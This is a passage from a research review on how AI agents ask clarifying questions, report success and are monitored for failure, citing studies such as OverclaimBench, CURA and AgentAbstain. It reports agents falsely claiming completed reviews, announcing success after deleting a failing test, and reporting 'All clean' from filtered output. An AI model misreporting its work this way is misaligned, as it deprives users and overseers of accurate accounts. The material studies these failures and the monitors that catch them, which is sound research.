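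### Whether questions track failure

All these experiments test whether agents ask questions when information is missing. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also compared agents' questions with their failures. It gave nine agents 74 web-browsing tasks, each in its original wording and as four simulated users would phrase it. An older user, for instance, might leave out a detail or ask to see a draft before the agent sends anything. The study checked whether agents asked these users more questions on tasks that they also failed with the original wording.

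Agents asked for clarification only slightly more often when the original request had failed than when it had succeeded. On tasks that required an action, such as a booking or a message, they asked in 31% of runs when the original request had failed and 26% when it had succeeded. On tasks that required finding information, the figures were 7.5% and 2.9%. Treating a question as a yes-or-no signal of failure gives an AUROC of about 0.52 for both kinds of task, barely above chance. On information tasks, failure was more likely when agents asked a question, but they asked none on more than nine in ten of the tasks they had failed.

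The comparison has weaknesses. The published rates have no confidence intervals, and they pool agents that differ widely in how often they ask. On action tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked in 53.5% of runs with simulated users and Grok 4.6 in 2.8%. Agents could also ask in the original-wording run, so it isn't quite a rerun without asking. It mainly shows whether the task was hard for that agent even with complete instructions.

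Many of the questions agents asked on action tasks were closer to approval requests than to clarification requests, and didn't express doubt. Agents asked questions in 78% of runs where the user had requested a review before the final step, mostly to get confirmation, but in only 16% of runs where the user had told them to act. Of all 609 questions, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about requirements the user had already stated.

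It is also unclear whether asking helped. When Li and colleagues compared runs of the same task with and without a question, runs with a question scored higher for four models and lower for five. On information tasks, agents that asked about an omitted requirement met it in only 10 of 33 cases (30%), compared with 61% when the original instructions stated those requirements. On action tasks, agents that asked met the requirement in 14 of 20 cases (70%).

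Agents may ask more on tasks that are going badly, so the researchers also tested GPT-6 Astra when it had to ask at least one question before acting. Its average score on the simulated users' requests went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference well within what chance could produce. On action tasks with complete original instructions, the average fell from 0.583 to 0.472.

Bad answers explain much of that fall. In the five action tasks that went from success to failure, the simulated user had added a constraint that wasn't in the instructions, such as a year that didn't match the website's data, and the agent obeyed it. In the main experiment, 78% of the simulated answers added details absent from the task and 9% contradicted it. Real users may know better what they want, so the result is better evidence about the harm of asking an unreliable source unnecessary questions than about the value of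 asking in general.

### Asking at a guaranteed loss

Even when the value of help is known exactly, models don't reserve their questions for cases where it is worth having. An experiment by You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, gave seven open models 2,291 multiple-choice questions. For each one, the model could answer alone or consult an expert with a stated accuracy. A correct answer earned 1 point from either source and a wrong one earned 0, but consulting the expert cost a fixed fee and a charge for waiting. If the model's chance of being right is $z$, the expert's accuracy is $a$, the fee is $c$ and the waiting charge is $w$, consulting gives the higher expected score when

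$$z<a-c-w.$$

If an expert is 80% accurate and consulting it carries no fee but a waiting charge of 0.1 points, a model should consult whenever its own answer is less than 70% likely to be right. At the highest waiting charge, 1.5 points, it should never consult, because even a correct expert answer leaves it with at most −0.5 points, which is worse than giving a wrong answer itself. The seven models still asked for help in 20.8% to 94.1% of trials at that charge.

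Models asked more often when they were less confident. The researchers estimated confidence from the probabilities that each model assigned to the answer options, after correcting them against known results. When there was no charge for waiting, models consulted the expert on 38 to 98% of the questions in their least confident tenth and 0 to 52% of those in their most confident tenth. After adjustment for the expert's accuracy and the costs, a model's odds of asking fell by 30 to 61% when its odds of being right doubled.

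But much of the asking had little to do with what the help was worth. When there was no penalty for consulting the expert, raising its stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6. Four models asked more often, by 12 to 14 percentage points, when a small penalty for waiting was introduced. Five models also asked more often when told that the expert would reply after zero seconds, although this had no effect on their score. Asking even when it guarantees a loss, and more often because of irrelevant wording, looks more like habit than a judgment about need.

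All seven models identified the stated cost correctly at least 97% of the time. In a separate numerical task, however, they were given their own accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the cost, and chose the higher-scoring option in only 58.5 to 69.0% of trials. When the prompt stated both expected scores, they chose correctly in 83.4 to 99.7% of trials.

These models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and answered with a single digit and no reasoning. The task involved no tools, and the expert supplied an answer rather than a missing instruction. A wider test covered 46 models, including some of OpenAI's recent ones. At the highest charge, 28 of them clearly asked for help in more than 5% of trials, and 16 did so in more than half.

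In another experiment, You and colleagues let eight models answer trivia questions or pass them to a larger model. They then kept both sets of answers fixed and used the rule above to choose between them, which earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. The rule did at least as well when it used the model's average accuracy instead of its confidence in each answer, so the gain came from weighing the points at stake correctly, not from knowing which answers were doubtful.

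## Final reports of success and outside signs of failure

An agent normally ends a run with a report, and many users judge the work from that report alone. The report includes a binary self-assessment, in which the agent says either that the task is done or that it isn't. This can be scored by claim precision, the share of completion claims that are true, and by admission rate, the share of failed runs in which the agent reports the failure.

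Claim precision means little without the base rate of success. An agent that writes "done" after every run has a claim precision equal to its base rate, but its reports don't help a user find the failures. The same is true of an agent that always states the same confidence.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined runs from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated personal apps, where the agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field. Two of the four agent designs were built to write "success" whenever they finished. The other two sometimes wrote "fail", but they wrote "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs where they gave a status.

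Advani also sorted 1,730 failed customer-service runs by their closing messages. Agents claimed success in 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs, but in only 3% of the failed telecom runs. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the result, which may have discouraged false claims. But telecom was the only one of the three domains with this check, so something else about its tasks could explain the difference.

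### Wrong beliefs and false accounts

An agent may falsely claim to have completed a task because it wrongly believes the result is correct. For example, it may change some code, see its tests pass and report a fix when the bug remains. It may also give a false account of its work, such as claiming to have run tests that it never ran. Detecting a wrong belief requires checking the result, but a false account can be detected from the record of the run. The two problems can occur separately, since an agent can misreport its steps on a task that succeeded or report them accurately on one that failed.

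*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. In one conversation, a user reported missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that should have created them, and said that this ensured the tables existed. The agent had made the change but was wrong about its effect. The routine discarded every command because each block of commands began with a comment. In another, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line giving the number of files checked (236), then reported "All clean". That line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error.

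Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that users challenged and agents then conceded were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, and 13.3% misreported an action, a quantity or the result of a check. Such misreports are probably undercounted, because a user is more likely to notice software that doesn't work than a test that never ran.

In a separate random sample of 435 reports, 37.2% contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support. Such a claim can be as minor as a wrong file count.

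Another model can check an agent's account. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the records of the runs, with instructions based on their own error categories. It flagged 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of its flags were right. When they only asked it to find unfaithful claims, it flagged 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of its flags were right.

Judging whether the work succeeded may be harder. Advani asked five language models whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks, and no combination of model and prompt had an AUROC above 0.65, even with the full task specification. Confident closing messages misled the judges. The judges were much older models, such as GPT-4o, so progress in the models may explain some of the difference between the two studies.

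### Reviews that skip files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built OverclaimBench to test whether agents give false accounts of their work. Agents review a set of files in five scenarios: planning a software team's work, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service's security, reviewing a cloud configuration, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. They are also prompted to report how they scoped their review. All the files fit into each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

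The researchers counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it reached the agent. This test is lenient because an agent can pass it with a keyword search. A language model then sorted the final reports of incomplete reviews into admissions, omissions (the report doesn't mention the gap) and overclaims (the report explicitly claims a full review). Smyth and colleagues call both omissions and overclaims "misleading".

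They tested 12 models, most of them in 100 runs each. The table shows six of these and the overall result:

| Model | Complete | Admission | Omission | Overclaim | Admission rate among incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 4% |
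| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% | 18% |
| All 12 models | 32.1% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 35.9% | 19.6% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, and 80.4% of those incomplete reviews were misleading. Even if agents had claimed completeness in every complete review, only 47% of all their claims of completeness would have been true. Grok 4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 10% of its incomplete reviews, the lowest share of any model, but it didn't mention the unread files in another 66%, so counting only explicit claims would miss most of its misleading reviews.

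Each scenario contained one to four planted defects. Agents missed 32.4% of them in complete reviews, 42.0% in reviews with an omission, and 58.2% in reviews with an overclaim, about 1.8 times the rate for complete reviews.

Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't, so what they read explains most of the difference in misses, and the false claim itself doesn't cause them. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8% of defects, even more than those that made the false claim. Admissions may therefore be most common when the gap is serious, although they were also more common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to find. In both cases, a user who reads an admission knows to look further.

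Smyth and colleagues also ran 1,200 reviews in which they either required the main agent to hand part of the work to other agents, called subagents, or prohibited it from doing so. Requiring subagents led to more complete reviews. But 83 to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading, depending on the model. Delegation also makes it harder to distinguish a false account from a wrong belief, because the main agent may repeat a subagent's false summary without knowing it is false.

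### The rate in real use

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports a far lower rate for serious cases. Zhang's team at Transluce, a research organisation, examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from SWE-chat and some from Transluce's own work. They looked for "overselling", which means describing the work to the user more favourably than the evidence supports. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then announced "Integration Tests Converted". A language model flagged severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own.

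Much of the difference from OverclaimBench comes from what the two studies count. OverclaimBench's figure of 80.4% is the misleading share of incomplete reviews, and the share of all runs is 54.6%. OverclaimBench also counts any undisclosed gap, whether or not it matters. Transluce's full published rubric reserves "severe" for flagrant conduct, such as reading a failed test and reporting success, and for serious consequences, such as untested code going live. Under it, an agent that lists a page link as "verified working" without being able to see the page has oversold its work, but not severely. A second model also argued against each severe verdict and could overturn it.

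Yang and colleagues also used reports from SWE-chat but counted minor errors, so their figure of 37.2% suggests how much the severity test matters. The tasks differ as well. Smyth and colleagues developed their scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus. They made them demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaims, so their rates describe long, tedious reviews rather than ordinary coding sessions.

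### Completion claims on desktop tasks

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, compared completion claims with results on *OSWorld*, a benchmark of 369 tasks on a real computer desktop. They used the 361 tasks that don't need a Google Drive account. Their main agent consists of three instances of one model, qwen3.7-plus. A "gate" checks whether the task is possible, a planner sets milestones, and an executor works on the desktop for up to 100 steps. They compared it with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much smaller open model:

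| | qwen3.7-plus agent | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 80.3% (290 tasks) | 31.3% (113 tasks) |
| Completion claims | 331 | 214 |
| False completion claims | 64 | 118 |
| Claim precision | 80.7% | 44.9% |
| Runs in which the agent declared failure | 0 | 142 |

The stronger agent claimed success in 64 of its 71 failed runs and reported failure in none. Of the other seven runs, six ran out of steps and one was stopped by a content filter.

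The stronger agent's claims of success were true more often, but they gave almost no information about whether it had succeeded. Its claim precision was 0.4 points above its base rate, compared with 13.6 points for the weaker agent. Treating the claim as a yes-or-no signal of success gives an AUROC of 0.51 for the stronger agent and 0.69 for the weaker one.

The weaker agent's 142 declarations of failure overstate how well it recognized failure. Its 214 completion claims and the 147 runs that reached the step limit add up to 361, which suggests that nearly all the declarations came when it had run out of steps. Only 130 of its failed runs ended without a completion claim, so if no run contained both a completion claim and a declaration of failure, at least 12 declarations were wrong because they came in runs that had succeeded. Its admission rate was therefore at most 52%.

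Kumar and colleagues conclude that greater capability improved the agent's work and removed its willingness to report trouble. But their two agents differ in more than capability, so the comparison can't show how a single agent's expressed doubt changes as it improves. The stronger agent's executor began only after the gate had classified the task as possible. Its prompt included instructions to use the failure command only for unrecoverable errors and not to second-guess the gate, although an earlier instruction was to declare failure as soon as a task seemed impossible. The gate wrongly passed seven impossible tasks. In four of them, the executor wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible and then deferred to the gate.

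The prompt can't fully explain the false claims of completion, because the executor could still have mentioned a problem when it made them. It acknowledged no obstacle in 61 of the 64 claims. Its reasoning, however, included phrases such as "not working" or "different approach" in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. Failed runs were longer, which gave such phrases more chances to appear. In one failed run, the executor wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" and later reported that the task was done.

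Run length alone predicts success better than the completion claim does. The stronger agent's completion claims were true 88% of the time when it made them within ten steps, but only 41% of the time when it made them after more than 50 steps.

### How the alarm works

Kumar and colleagues built CURA (Certified Runtime Alarms for Computer-Use Agents) to detect failing runs without relying on the agent's final report. It looks at the agent's screenshots, actions, timing and written reasoning, and it doesn't call a language model. At each step it updates six signals:

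- the share of the last ten steps in which the reasoning contained a phrase such as "not working"
- how unusual the step was in its duration, screen change and amount of text, compared with steps of the same type in successful runs
- how far the next screen differed from the prediction of a simple model fitted to successful runs
- the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the agent wrote
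- how the run's steps were spread over the screens it had visited
- how new the recent screens were, with less novelty counting as more risk

CURA puts the signals on a common scale and adds them up. If $s_{j,t}$ is the value of signal $j$ at step $t$, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are its mean and standard deviation in a set of successful runs, the risk score for the step is

$$S_t=\sum_j \text{sign}_j\,\frac{s_{j,t}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j},$$

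where $\text{sign}_j$ is 1 or −1, so that a higher score always means more risk.

One odd step is weak evidence of failure, so the alarm uses a running total. This method, called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), comes from industrial quality control, where Page introduced it in 1954. The total starts at zero and changes at each step:

$$W_t=\max\bigl(0,\;W_{t-1}+S_t-0.5\bigr)$$

The alarm sounds when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $\theta$. Suppose the threshold is 16.97, one of those Kumar and colleagues used. If each step scores 2.5, the total rises by 2 per step and the alarm sounds at the ninth step. If the agent recovers after four such steps and each later step scores −1.5, the total falls from 8 to zero in four steps. The total can't go below zero, so a long stretch of smooth work can't lower it further and delay a later alarm.

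### The threshold and its guarantee

The threshold depends only on successful runs. Kumar and colleagues set aside some of these runs for calibration and chose a limit $\alpha$ on the false-alarm rate, the share of successful runs in which the alarm sounds. Starting from a high threshold, they tested whether the data ruled out a false-alarm rate above $\alpha$, then moved to lower thresholds until a test failed. They kept the last threshold that passed. This procedure, called Learn-then-Test, guarantees that

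$$\Pr\bigl(\text{false-alarm rate at }\hat\theta\le\alpha\bigr)\ge0.95,$$

where the probability is over the choice of calibration runs.

The observed false-alarm rate has to be well below the limit to pass. With a limit of 10%, the alarm sounded in 19 of the 290 successful runs, or 6.6%. If the true rate were 10%, there would be only about a 3% chance of 19 or fewer false alarms.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, so an alarm that never sounds would satisfy it without detecting any failures. The guarantee also holds only if future successful runs resemble the calibration runs. When Kumar and colleagues gave the agent a stronger planner and kept the old threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled.

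### What the alarm detects

The table compares CURA with two simpler alarms, one that applies CUSUM to the token count alone and one that sounds at a fixed step. All three used the same method to set the threshold:

| Limit on false alarms | CURA: false alarms | CURA: failures detected | CURA: median steps left | Token alarm: failures detected | Step alarm: failures detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
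| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 | 26.8% | 18.3% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 | 33.8% | 33.8% |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 | 38.0% | 46.5% |

At the 10% limit, CURA detected 30 of the 71 failures, with a median of 31 steps remaining. It also raised 19 false alarms, so about 61% of its alarms were correct, on tasks where 20% of runs failed. In 200 repetitions that tested the alarm on successful runs not used for fitting or calibration, CURA detected 41% of failures on average, with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%.

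The 31 steps of warning apply only to the failures that CURA detected, which tended to be long. The median failed run lasted 23 steps. The median warning shrinks as the limit loosens because a lower threshold adds shorter failures to the group, not because it makes the alarm sound later in any run. CURA detected 17 of 28 failures on tasks involving several applications, but only two of nine in the web browser and none of the five in the media player and document editor. The failures it missed typically ended quickly, with a confident claim of success.

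After a run has ended, its total token count predicts failure nearly as well as CURA's whole set of signals. The token count alone had an AUROC of 0.802. A score combining eight signals, including the token count, reached 0.828, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). When the researchers repeated every fitting and selection step without the test runs, the combined score's AUROC fell to 0.802, the same as that of the token count alone.

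The other signals help more during a run, when its final token count is unknown. Even so, at the 10% limit CURA catches only six more of the 71 failures than the token alarm does. It catches one more at the 5% limit and 16 more at the 20% limit.

Each agent may also need its own combination of signals. On UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which tended to fail by repeating itself, run length alone gave an AUROC of 0.784, and adding the visual signals lowered it to 0.768.

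### Recovering failed runs

An early alarm helps only if someone can act on it. Kumar and colleagues reran 70 of the 71 failed tasks with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, as a supervisor. The alarm used the threshold for the 20% limit. When it sounded, the supervisor read the plan and recent steps, then either sent a correction or made the agent plan again. The supervisor intervened at most twice per task. The alarm sounded in 38 of the 70 reruns, and 23 of the 70 succeeded.

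In a comparison without the alarm, Claude Opus 5 planned every previously failed task from the start, and 23 runs succeeded, the same number as with the alarm. The alarm called on this stronger model in only 54% of runs. But some of these tasks would have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, and Kumar and colleagues consider 13 of the recoveries in each group consistent with ordinary variation between runs. They didn't test a supervisor that stepped in at random moments, so the experiment can't show how much the alarm's timing contributed.

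Interventions can also spoil runs that would have succeeded. The researchers also used the supervisor in reruns of the 46 successful tasks on which the alarm had sounded, and eight failed. With the 23 recoveries and these eight losses, the number of solved tasks rises from 290 to 305, or 84.5%. This probably overstates the gain, because results can vary between runs and the researchers reran nearly every failed task but only 46 of the 290 successful ones. Stopping runs at the alarm instead of calling a supervisor would have saved 28% of the tokens, but at the threshold tested it would have cut the share of solved tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%.

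A monitor of this kind can't detect a wrong plan that the agent carries out without trouble, as happened in the task left out of the reruns. The agent had to edit a document, but its plan rested on wrong assumptions about the required style, and it scored 0.29. When the researchers supplied a plan with the right content, the same executor scored 0.99. Nothing in its behaviour distinguished the two runs, so only a check of the plan or the finished document could have revealed the mistake.

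## What a falling rate of questions can mean

When a new version of an agent asks its users fewer questions, it may be failing less often, or it may have stopped noticing or reporting its doubts. The request rate (the share of runs in which the agent asks for clarification) also falls when users give the agent easier work or when a developer changes the software around it, so the rate alone can't show whether to trust the agent more or less.

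### Three changes that give the same rate

Some runs would fail if the agent asked nothing, and the rest would succeed anyway. Let $e$ be the share that would fail, $s$ the chance that the agent asks a question on one of those, and $f$ the chance that it asks on one of the rest. Questions come from both groups, so

$$\text{request rate}=e\,s+(1-e)\,f.$$

A failed run in which the agent asked nothing is an unflagged error. Unflagged errors make up $e(1-s)$ of all runs.

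Suppose $e$ is 40%, $s$ is 50% and $f$ is 20%. Of 100 runs, 40 would fail without a question, and the agent asks on 20 of them. It also asks on 12 of the other 60. The request rate is 32%, and 20% of all runs are unflagged errors. Then the developer releases an update, and the request rate drops to 26%. A change in any one of the three quantities could have caused this:

| | Before the update | More capable agent | Agent that misses more of its errors | Agent that asks fewer needless questions |
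|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would fail without a question ($e$) | 40% | **20%** | 40% | 40% |
| Asks when it would fail ($s$) | 50% | 50% | **35%** | 50% |
| Asks when it would succeed ($f$) | 20% | 20% | 20% | **10%** |
| Request rate | 32% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Unflagged errors, share of all runs | 20% | 10% | 26% | 20% |
| Error rate among runs without a question | 29.4% | 13.5% | 35.1% | 27.0% |
| Share of questions that were needed | 62.5% | 38.5% | 53.8% | 76.9% |

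Both users receive the same number of questions, but the user of the more capable agent gets half as many unflagged errors as before, while the user of the agent that misses more of its errors gets almost a third more.

The identity can also be written as $f+e(s-f)$. If only $e$, $s$ or $f$ changes, the request rate changes by $(s-f)\,\Delta e$, $e\,\Delta s$ or $(1-e)\,\Delta f$, respectively. In the example, $0.3\times(-0.20)$, $0.4\times(-0.15)$ and $0.6\times(-0.10)$ each equal −6 percentage points. Greater capability lowers $e$, but this reduces the number of questions only if $s$ is larger than $f$. An agent that asks at random has $s=f$, so it would ask just as often after halving its failures.

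### Checking the runs without a question

The error rate among runs without a question is the unflagged errors divided by all the runs in which the agent didn't ask:

$$\frac{e(1-s)}{1-\text{request rate}}$$

Before the update, this failure rate is 29.4% (20 failures in 68 runs). It falls by more than half for the more capable agent and rises for the agent that misses more of its errors. It falls only slightly for the agent that drops needless questions, because the same 20 failures are spread over 74 runs instead of 68.

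An analyst can measure this error rate directly by checking a random sample of these runs. No user reply affected them, so their results show what happens when the agent doesn't ask. However, distinguishing 29.4% from 27.0% would take thousands of checks.

Precision, the share of questions that were needed, is harder to measure because it requires rerunning tasks with questions disabled. It is also easier to misread, because it falls both for the more capable agent and for the agent that misses more of its errors. It falls further for the more capable agent, which has fewer failures left to ask about, so a developer who tracked only precision would judge the better update to be the worse one.

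The error rate among runs without a question can be misleading too when several things change at once. Suppose the update lowers $e$ to 30% but also lowers $s$ to 40%. The request rate is again 26%, and the error rate among runs without a question falls from 29.4% to 24.3%. Users are better off, but the agent now asks about a smaller share of the runs it would fail. If the lower error rate leads users to check less of its work, they will rely on a weakened warning signal.

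Separating these effects takes all three measurements. If $r$ is the request rate, $u$ the error rate among runs without a question and $p$ the precision, then

$$e=u(1-r)+p\,r,\qquad s=\frac{p\,r}{e},\qquad f=\frac{(1-p)\,r}{1-e}.$$

For the mixed update, $p$ is 46.2%, which gives $e=0.18+0.12=0.30$ and $s=0.12/0.30=0.40$. These equations can't show why $e$ fell, because easier tasks lower it just as a more capable agent does. The old and new versions therefore have to attempt the same tasks.

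### Losing the signal or raising the threshold

An agent may miss more of its errors because it has become worse at telling hard cases from easy ones, or because it tells them apart as well as before but now needs stronger doubts before it asks. Signal-detection theory separates these two causes.

The theory treats the agent as if it had some amount of evidence that the run will fail, and as if it asked whenever that amount passed a threshold. The evidence varies from run to run along a bell curve, and the curve for runs that would fail sits higher than the curve for the rest. If $z$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.2)\approx-0.84$, then

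$$d'=z(s)-z(f),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\bigl[z(s)+z(f)\bigr].$$

The distance between the two curves is $d'$, which measures discrimination. The position of the threshold is $c$, and a higher $c$ means that the agent needs more evidence before it asks. Applied to the example, with $e$ fixed at 40%, the formulas give:

| | $s$ | $f$ | $d'$ | $c$ | Request rate | Error rate among runs without a question |
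|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.42 | 32% | 29.4% |
| Higher threshold only | 42% | 15% | 0.84 | 0.61 | 26% | 31.1% |
| Agent that misses more of its errors | 35% | 20% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 26% | 35.1% |
| No discrimination, same threshold | 34% | 34% | 0 | 0.42 | 34% | 40.0% |

In the last row, the agent loses all its discrimination, so its questions no longer help predict failure, yet its request rate rises by two points. A steady request rate therefore doesn't prove that an agent's judgment is as good as before.

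If only the threshold has risen, an instruction to ask more readily can restore the agent's earlier rates, with a question on 50% of the runs it would fail and 20% of the others. If $d'$ has fallen to 0.46, the same instruction can still bring the first rate back to 50%, but the agent will then ask needlessly on 32% of the other runs.

Real models differ in their thresholds as well as their discrimination. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two small models on a benchmark that tests whether a model calls a tool when it should. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma seldom called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have. Models of the same size can also have different thresholds. When Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a given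 tool was wise, one release of Mistral-Small-24B said yes too rarely and a later release said yes too often.

### Two model updates compared

In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the same two quantities in 17 models working as agents. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair and stop on the other because of a single change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting evidence. Stopping includes refusing the task as well as asking about it, so the results cover more than clarification requests.

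Two pairs of successive models in this test resemble the worked example. The table gives the rates implied by the published values of $d'$ and $c$:

| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops when it should | 71% | 66% | 56% | 46% |
| Stops when it shouldn't | 21% | 9% | 13% | 8% |
| Stops overall | 46% | 37% | 34% | 27% |
| $d'$ | 1.37 | 1.78 | 1.27 | 1.32 |
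| $c$ | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.76 |

In both families, the newer model stopped about eight percentage points less often. GPT-5.5 mostly made fewer needless stops, because its discrimination improved while its threshold for stopping rose. DeepSeek V4 Pro's threshold also rose, but its discrimination stayed about the same, and it missed more of the stops it should have made. Among runs in which the agent didn't stop, the share that needed a stop remained 27% for the GPT models and rose from 34% to 37% for the DeepSeek models.

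Liu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's training rewarded action, which would fit the pattern, but the experiment doesn't test this. The agents also attempted each task only once, so the estimates of $d'$ are uncertain by about 0.25 in either direction. The rise in DeepSeek's threshold is better established, at an estimated 0.27 with a 95% interval of 0.14 to 0.41.

A single sentence in the prompt can move the threshold further than that. Liu and colleagues told DeepSeek V4 Pro that it could ask a question or decline if an important detail was unclear. Its $c$ fell from 0.76 to 0.38, below that of the older model, while $d'$ barely changed, from 1.32 to 1.35. The agent then stopped on 14.5% of the tasks it should have carried out, up from 7.6%. The same sentence also lowered the thresholds of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability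 in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern in how models refuse unsafe requests.

A prompt that tells the agent to ask more readily can serve as a test after an update. If the new version, given this prompt, catches as many of its errors as the old one and asks no more needless questions, it has kept its ability to tell when a question is needed.

It is harder to establish whether an agent that went ahead had noticed the problem. Liu and colleagues studied tasks in which the reason to stop appeared only during the work. In 74% of the failures, a tool had returned the decisive information before the agent carried on. They call this mostly a failure of compliance, not awareness. But an agent may receive a fact without grasping its importance. In one task, location records placed a walker at two points about seven kilometres apart within ten minutes, and none of the models in question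 remarked on it. The agents' written reasoning is better evidence. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws partly on 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more on complex tasks, but its requests for clarification increased faster.

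Anthropic takes this as a sign of "some calibration about its own uncertainty", but warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. If $s$ and $f$ did not vary between tasks, the identity would limit any rise in the request rate to a factor of $s/f$, however much harder the tasks became. A rate that more than doubles would then imply that the agent is more than twice as likely to ask when it would fail as when it would succeed.

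But $s$ and $f$ need not be the same on all tasks. A complex task involves more decisions that the agent could ask the user about, whether or not it would get them wrong. An agent that asked on 10% of simple tasks and 25% of complex ones, regardless of whether it would fail, would produce the same pattern. Its questions would help identify difficult tasks, but not which attempts at them were going wrong.

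Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons why Claude Code stopped. The most common were:

- to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%)
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%)
- to ask for missing credentials or access (12%)
- to get approval or confirmation before an action (11%)

Requests for test results, credentials and approval make up 44% of stops. A company could eliminate many of these by letting the agent run the tests itself, giving it the credentials in advance and telling it that it may act without asking. The agent would then stop much less often, but its judgment of its own uncertainty would not have changed.

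The figures closest to a falling rate of questions come from Anthropic's staff, whose average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. This seems to match the more capable agent in the example, and growing capability is probably part of the explanation.

The figures can't confirm it, however. Interventions could fall while questions rose, because people make the interventions and the agent asks the questions. People may step in less because the agent needs less correction, or because they have come to trust it and have stopped watching closely. Anthropic also didn't match questions to errors, so there is no error rate for the sessions in which the agent asked nothing.

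The two trends also cover different work, since the success rate includes only the hardest category of tasks and the average number of interventions includes all sessions. Claude itself judged both how complex each session was and whether it succeeded. If Claude tended to accept the agent's account of the work, an agent that had become better at making its work sound finished would have appeared more successful.

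The expected fall in questions also depends on the starting success rate, so knowing that success doubled is not enough to calculate it. With the example's values of $s$ and $f$, a rise in success from 20% to 40% would lower the request rate from 44% to 38%. A rise from 45% to 90% would lower it from about 37% to 23%.

### Different models, users and instructions

Switching to another model can change the request rate dramatically with hardly any effect on the results. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Journey*, tested 13 models on 30 long coding tasks, in which a simulated user revealed the requirements over many turns. They counted the share of an agent's turns that asked the user for information, a decision or confirmation, so their rates are per turn and include approval requests. The table compares two leading models and two open ones:

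| Model | Turns with a request | Requests relevant to the task | Tests of new functions passed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.2% | 85% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.6% | 91% | 51.5% |
| Hy3 | 54.1% | 79% | 38.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 12.7% | 89% | 40.5% |

A company that replaced Claude Opus 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol would see questions fall by two thirds but would get about the same share of working functions. Hy3 asked nearly as often as Claude Opus 5 but did much worse, and GLM-5.1 matched Hy3's results with a quarter as many questions. Deng and colleagues say that frequent asking helps models recover what the user wants. That may well be true of a given model, but across these four, the rate of questions does not indicate the quality of the work.

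The request rate also varied with the type of user. Averaged over the 13 models, agents made a request in 40.3% of turns with a simulated software architect and 19.6% with a simulated product manager. If product managers' share of the turns on a product rose from half to four fifths over a year, with architects making up the rest, the request rate would fall from 29.9% to 23.7% without any change in the agents. This is about the same drop as in the worked example.

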